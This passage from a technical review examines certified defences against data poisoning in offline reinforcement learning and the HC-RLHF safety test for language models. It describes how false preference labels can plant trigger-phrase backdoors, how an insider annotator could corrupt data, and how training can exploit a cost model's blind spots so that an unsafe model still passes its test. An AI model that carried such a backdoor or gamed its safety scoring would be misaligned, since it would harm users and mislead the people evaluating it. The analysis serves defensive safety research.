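The certificate guarantees only that the action stays the same, not that it is safe. If the genuine data happened to make a harmful dose look good, all 50 sub-policies may vote for it. *COPA* also computes a lower bound on the total reward by following every course of events that changed votes could cause and taking the lowest total. This method works only in deterministic environments, so it can't be used for patients.

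In a Seldonian algorithm, voting would fit best in candidate selection, where false records can steer the search towards harmful policies. Dividing the safety data the same way would leave too few records in each part. With 30 records in each of 50 parts, Hoeffding's bound in the two-dose example subtracts 0.89 from each part's estimate, so even a very good policy would fail the safety test on almost every part.

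### Later certificates

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the partition with differential privacy, a technique developed to protect personal data. It adds random noise during training, so that changing a few records can only slightly change the probability of any result. If changing r records can multiply these probabilities by at most e^η, apart from a small remainder δ′, then

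average reward after the attack ≥ e^(−η) × (average reward without it − b × δ′)

where b is the largest possible total reward. With η = 0.1 and a negligible δ′, the attack can cost at most about 10%. Unlike the reward bound in *COPA*, this one allows for chance and for continuous actions such as doses.

More noise gives more protection but a worse policy. These are the results for one learning algorithm, a deep Q-network, on clean data:

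| Method | Freeway: reward | Freeway: changes tolerated | Breakout: reward | Breakout: changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.1 | – | 385.4 | – |
| *COPA*, 50 parts | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, least noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Liu and colleagues, most noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

Tolerance here is the number of trajectories that can be changed, averaged over the states encountered. In Freeway, the noise method tolerates three to ten times as many changes as *COPA* at about the same reward. In Breakout, its strongest setting reduces the reward by 30% and protects against changes to about 17 of the 3,648 trajectories in a file.

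Liu and colleagues also report that in Freeway their method keeps at least half of the reward with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for *COPA*. The comparison looks unfair because *COPA* tolerates a number of changes rather than a share, so a larger file lowers its percentage. The *COPA* figure evidently comes from a much larger file than their Freeway file, which has 976 trajectories, since 0.008% of 976 is less than one.

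A more basic obstacle is that Liu and colleagues measure the reward by playing each game 500 times with the trained policies. Nobody can test a new insulin policy this way, and a user who could safely run it 500 times would have little need for a safety test.

Certificates for other kinds of learning suggest that the guaranteed numbers are pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) obtains much stronger guarantees for classifiers by calculating how many changed labels each voting model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to corrupt it. When the models are robust, dividing the training data into a few large parts can work better than dividing it into many small ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes its certificates as conservative. When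 an attack altered 10% of the training data, voting among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from 24% to under 2% for one target.

### Choosing between them

| Approach | What the user must know | What it guarantees | Cost when the data are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the k largest weighted returns | k and the largest weight | A worse policy passes with probability at most δ | About a third more records in case A, for k = 10 |
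| Betting with an insurance cost | ε and the largest weight | The same, if each record has a chance of at most ε of being false | More than twice the records in case A, for ε = 1% |
| Corruption-robust learning | ε, unless the data cover everything | A loss that grows with ε or √ε, times unknown constants | Extra caution that remains however long the file |
| Voting among sub-policies | The number of changed records | The same action in a given state | Each sub-policy learns from a fraction of the file |
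| Training with noise | The number of changed records, and the policy's measured reward | A limit on the fall in average reward | A worse policy, by 5% to 30% in the games above |

Only the methods in the first two rows address the question that a safety test is used to answer. For a single decision with small weights, deleting the largest weighted returns is easier to defend than betting, because it makes no assumption about how the false records got into the data. Betting needs fewer records and suits accidental errors that occur independently.

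### Making the limit believable

Every approach in the table depends, at least in practice, on a limit on how much of the data is bad. Users can't confirm that limit from the data alone, so they need evidence from how the records were made and from checks against other sources. *COPA* warns users not to trust its guarantee blindly when an attack could change a large number of trajectories.

Provenance checks establish where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it since. An insulin pump could attach a cryptographic signature to each record, which would expose later alterations and stop outsiders from inserting fabricated records. Numbering the records consecutively would expose deletions. Neither method would detect a drifting sensor, since the pump would sign its wrong readings too. Comparing the pump's log with an independent source, such as the pharmacy's record of insulin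 supplied, can catch some of those errors.

Such checks also help the user count false records by source. If 20 clinics each contribute 75 records and one clinic's system may be compromised, k should be 75, because a single fault could spoil all of that clinic's records. The betting test's assumption that errors are independent would be wrong here.

A random audit can support a limit on ε, just as it could support a value of k for Panacea. To keep the total risk at 5%, the user could allow 2.5% for the audit and 2.5% for the safety test. Supporting a limit of 1% then requires about 370 checks that find no errors, and a limit of 0.1% requires about ten times as many.

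Checking only the records that matter most can take far less work. In case A, a file of 1,500 records contains about 180 high-dose successes. If an auditor verifies all of them, any remaining false record has a weighted return of at most 0.25, so 100 such records can raise the estimate by less than 0.02. Without the audit, 100 false records could raise it by up to 0.27.

The most dangerous records are rare enough to check by hand. In the ten-dose example, a genuine file of 1,500 patients contains only about ten with six or more high doses. Verifying those ten leaves no unchecked record with a weight above 1, while the attacker's best record has a weight of about a million.

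## Safety guarantees for language models trained on human preferences

A glucose meter records what an insulin dose did, but nothing comparable records the harm done by a chatbot's answer, so developers rely on people's judgements of the answers. In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the episode ends there. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, is

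Pr(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so a lead of 2 points means that people prefer A about 88% of the time. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A single score combines helpfulness and harm, which often conflict. A detailed answer to a question about making a drug is both helpful and dangerous. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people to judge the two separately. They used the helpfulness comparisons to train a reward model and the harm comparisons to train a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. The language model then learns to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. During training,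 a multiplier on the cost rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. Safe RLHF has no final test of whether the model meets the limit.

### High-Confidence RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds the missing test. Its method, HC-RLHF, defines the constraint function as

g(π) = E[C(x, y)] − τ

where C is the cost model's score for answer y to prompt x, and τ is the highest average cost the user will accept. As in the earlier algorithms, one part of the prompts serves to train a candidate and the rest to test it.

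Candidate selection maximises the reward under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ

K depends on δ, the number of answers in each training step and the size of the safety data. The paper's settings (δ = 0.1, 128 answers per step and 4,000 safety prompts) give a K of about 0.5, so the candidate's average cost has to be half a standard deviation below τ. The safety test itself requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. The larger margin compensates for the many adjustments that training makes on the same data, each of which can fit chance patterns.

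In the safety test, the candidate answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is at most τ, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns NSF, and the user may go back to the base model. (The paper's pseudocode compares the bound on the raw costs with 0, which is correct only when τ = 0.) The paper proves the Seldonian inequality, Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, assuming that the average cost is normally distributed. HC-RLHF is therefore quasi-Seldonian, although an appendix explains how to replace the t-test with Hoeffding's bound if the costs have known limits.

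This test needs no importance weights because an untried language model, unlike an untried insulin policy, can answer 4,000 prompts without anyone acting on the answers. Without weights, no single record can outweigh the rest. If the cost were 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, 40 false entries among the 4,000 could move the average by at most one percentage point. However, the test relies on the cost model's scores rather than real outcomes.

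### The experiments

The team tuned three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, and took the comparisons from *BeaverTails*, a public dataset described below. The baselines were the fine-tuned models and Safe RLHF with the same reward and cost models.

To measure the failure rate, the team ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, each time resampling 1,000 training examples. No run returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. Zero failures in 30 independent runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only just supports the 10% limit on failures. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training worked, but not that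 the test would have stopped a bad model.

A second experiment varied the limit, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 safety examples on LLaMA3.2-3B. HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Each setting was run only once, so the experiment gives little evidence about error rates. It does show that Safe RLHF can produce a model that misses the user's limit without warning the user.

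According to the cost model, 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's answers were safe. For an outside opinion, the team asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare answers to 100 test prompts:

| Model | Quality judged | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
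| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The advantage in helpfulness is fairly clear. The evidence for an advantage in harmlessness, which the guarantee is supposed to protect, is weaker, because chance alone would produce a difference about that large once in 10 or 20 such comparisons.

### What the bound limits

The test limits the average score that one cost model gives on prompts like those in the safety data, so it does not directly limit harm.

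A model's average cost can be acceptable even if many of its answers are harmful. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 18 average to 0. In a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, the fine-tuned model had an average cost of about 0, right at the limit τ = 0, yet the cost model classed 45% of its answers as unsafe. The theorem counts an NSF result as safe, but a user who gets one might go back to a model like this.

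The zero point is also a problem, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every cost would fit them equally well. Dai and colleagues solved this by also training their cost model on labels marking each answer as safe or unsafe, which puts the boundary near 0. HC-RLHF uses only comparisons, so its data do not determine what a cost of 0 means, and this weakens the figure of 97% to 99%. A constraint that compared the new model's average cost with the starting model's on the same prompts would avoid the problem, because a shift common to all scores would cancel.

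Finally, held-out prompts don't provide the independence that held-out patients do. In the earlier tests, a candidate that looked good by luck was tested on new outcomes. In HC-RLHF, training pushes the candidate towards answers that the cost model scores as harmless, including harmful answers that it scores too low. The safety test then uses the same cost model, so new prompts can show whether the low scores generalise, but not whether they are accurate. The paper's appendix describes this effect for rewards, where heavy optimisation raises the learned score while the real quality of the answers falls. It doesn't discuss the effect for costs.

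### From labels to the cost model

Crowdworkers in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) agreed with each other 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. Random choices between two answers would agree 50% of the time. If every question has a right answer and workers err independently at equal rates, these figures imply that about 10% of individual safety labels and 27% of individual comparisons are wrong.

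Randomly reversing labels mostly shrinks the gaps between scores. Suppose careful judges would call A more harmful than B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2.9 points. If 27% of the labels are reversed at random, the share falls to 71% and the gap to 0.9 points. With enough data, the answers stay in the same order, but their costs vary less. The confidence interval, measured in points of cost, therefore narrows as the labels get worse.

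Some annotation errors are systematic. If most annotators miss a dangerous drug interaction or share a prejudice, the cost model learns to assign a low cost to answers with these faults. More labels from the same people would make the model repeat the mistake more consistently.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found further errors caused by the training method. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and cause a harmless answer to be classed as unsafe merely because the others were even safer. They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. One answer told a novelist to have the character call a locksmith, and the model classed it as unsafe. These errors are false alarms, which make a test too strict, but the model can also miss a harmful answer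 written in bland language.

Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, trained on labels instead of comparisons, raised far fewer false alarms. But it passed 786 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, and human experts judged 72 of those (9%) to be unsafe. Even if all 214 answers it rejected were unsafe, it missed 72 of 286 unsafe answers, or a quarter. Pandit and colleagues did not test HC-RLHF's cost model, whose miss rate is unknown.

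A miss rate of a tenth would already matter. Suppose the cost is 1 for an answer that the cost model calls harmful and 0 for any other. The candidate gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts, and the user permits 9.5%. A cost model that misses a tenth of the harmful answers and raises no false alarms will report 9% on average. With δ = 0.1, the test behaves as follows:

| Safety prompts | Margin added, accurate cost model | Margin added, a tenth missed | Chance of passing, accurate | Chance of passing, a tenth missed |
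|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.22 points | 1.16 points | 4% | 23% |
| 4,000 | 0.61 points | 0.58 points | 1% | 43% |
| 16,000 | 0.30 points | 0.29 points | Under 0.1% | 82% |

The misses lower the estimate by one percentage point and make the margin slightly smaller. Again, more data make it easier for the unsafe candidate to pass.

Unrepresentative prompts cause a similar shift even when every score is right. The *BeaverTails* prompts come from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers, so ordinary users may be easier to serve safely than the test implies, though attackers may be harder. When Pandit and colleagues tried 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one, their cost model classed 98 of the Safe RLHF model's answers as unsafe. Suppose a model fails on 82% of jailbreaks and 5% of other prompts. The test measures a harm rate of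 5.8% if jailbreaks make up 1% of the safety data, but the true rate is 12.7% if they make up 10% of real use. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges this limit and assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after deployment.

Labels falsified on purpose are the hardest fault to notice. An attacker could mark harmful answers as harmless whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. If no safety prompt contains the phrase, the test never triggers the fault. If the phrase does appear, the corrupted cost model gives the harmful answers low scores and the candidate still passes.

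The confidence bound accounts only for random variation in which prompts ended up in the safety data and which answers the candidate gave, not for any of these faults.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Recent papers give very different impressions of how many false labels an attacker needs. *SAFER* (2025) cites two experiments from 2024. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a trigger. In the other, attackers manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels, chosen for their effect. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark in which the effect of poisoning grew log-linearly with the share of poisoned data, so even small amounts had a noticeable effect. The backdoors often responded to variations of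 the trigger that were absent from the training data, which makes them harder to find by searching for one phrase.

Some theoretical results are less alarming. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies how few comparisons an attacker must add to bring the trained policy close to a chosen target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 showing that an attacker who manipulates RLHF by adding comparisons may need many of them. The 2026 paper instead studies an attacker who flips existing labels.

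These results are compatible because the attackers have different goals. A backdoor changes behaviour in a few situations and can leave the rest unchanged, while steering a whole policy to a target requires outweighing the genuine data across many situations. The backdoor is more worrying for a safety test, because a model that behaves normally on ordinary prompts will pass.

An insider could also corrupt such small percentages of the data. *BeaverTails* contains 361,903 harmlessness comparisons from just over 70 crowdworkers. If they shared the work equally, one dishonest worker would have supplied up to 1.4% of the labels, several times the 0.3% in the flipping experiment. Ji and colleagues had a quality control department re-evaluate the annotations, which would make such an attack harder. None of these attacks has targeted HC-RLHF, so the number of planted labels needed for an unsafe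 model to pass its test is unknown.

### Successors

The clearest successor is RAD, a method from Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues' *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026). It addresses the weakness of averages by comparing the new model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. Ideally, the new model would have a lower cost at every percentile, from its mildest answers to its worst. Users can give the worst percentiles more weight, for instance by counting only the worst tenth of answers.

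In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 94% to 97% of answers as safe for five of the seven versions of RAD, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The other two versions scored 92% and 88%. The version that counted only the worst tenth of answers had a lower cost on those answers than Safe RLHF, but a somewhat higher average cost. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, the versions that emphasised the worst answers generally beat Safe RLHF with GPT-4o-mini as judge, though many comparisons were ties.

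RAD trains towards its constraint but has no held-out safety test, so it lacks the probabilistic guarantee that distinguished HC-RLHF. It also relies on a learned cost model. Chittepu and colleagues did not compare RAD with HC-RLHF. The two methods could naturally be combined by using RAD to train the candidate and returning it only if it passes a test based on a confidence bound on the worst costs. Nobody appears to have published this combination, or to have used HC-RLHF on a model with more than 3 billion parameters.

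### A probability about a score

The main argument for HC-RLHF is that the alternatives guarantee less. As with the penalty for low blood sugar, nobody knows in advance how much weight a penalty on harmful answers needs. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that this problem is common in post-training. Users want to specify an outcome, such as an acceptable level of risk, but most algorithms require a setting, such as a penalty weight, whose effect users must find by trial and error. Even *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, which uses a fixed penalty, proves only that the best possible solution to its training problem nearly satisfies the limit on average cost. Training may not find that solution, and the method doesn't test whether it did. HC-RLHF at least tests the finished model on new prompts and can withhold it if it fails.

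The objection is that most readers will miss the technical meaning of "unsafe" in the theorem. According to the abstract, the probability that HC-RLHF returns an unsafe solution is no greater than the user's threshold. A hospital or regulator could read this as a 90% assurance against harmful advice, but it concerns the average output of a network trained on labels that annotators often disagreed about. Readers would place less trust in a method that penalized unsafe output without a safety test.

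The objection is a stronger criticism of how people may use the result than of the test itself, because a test that uses an imperfect score still catches training that has failed by that score. But any report of the stated probability should include the cost model's error rate on the candidate's answers, and measuring that rate requires human judgment.

The safety test need not require many human labels. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* uses held-out data to correct the predictions of an imperfect model, and the same method would work for an imperfect cost model. In the example with a 10% harm rate, people could label 1,000 further answers from the candidate. The test would take the average difference between their labels and the cost model's, and add it to the cost model's average for the 4,000 scored answers. The corrected estimate would centre on 10% instead of 9%,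 with a margin of about 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 points from the 1,000 human labels alone. Since people would be judging the candidate's own answers, the correction would also account for harmful answers that the candidate had learned to give because the cost model rates them as safe. It would still miss any harm that the human judges miss, and the level of agreement in *BeaverTails* suggests that a single judge gets about one safety label in ten wrong.
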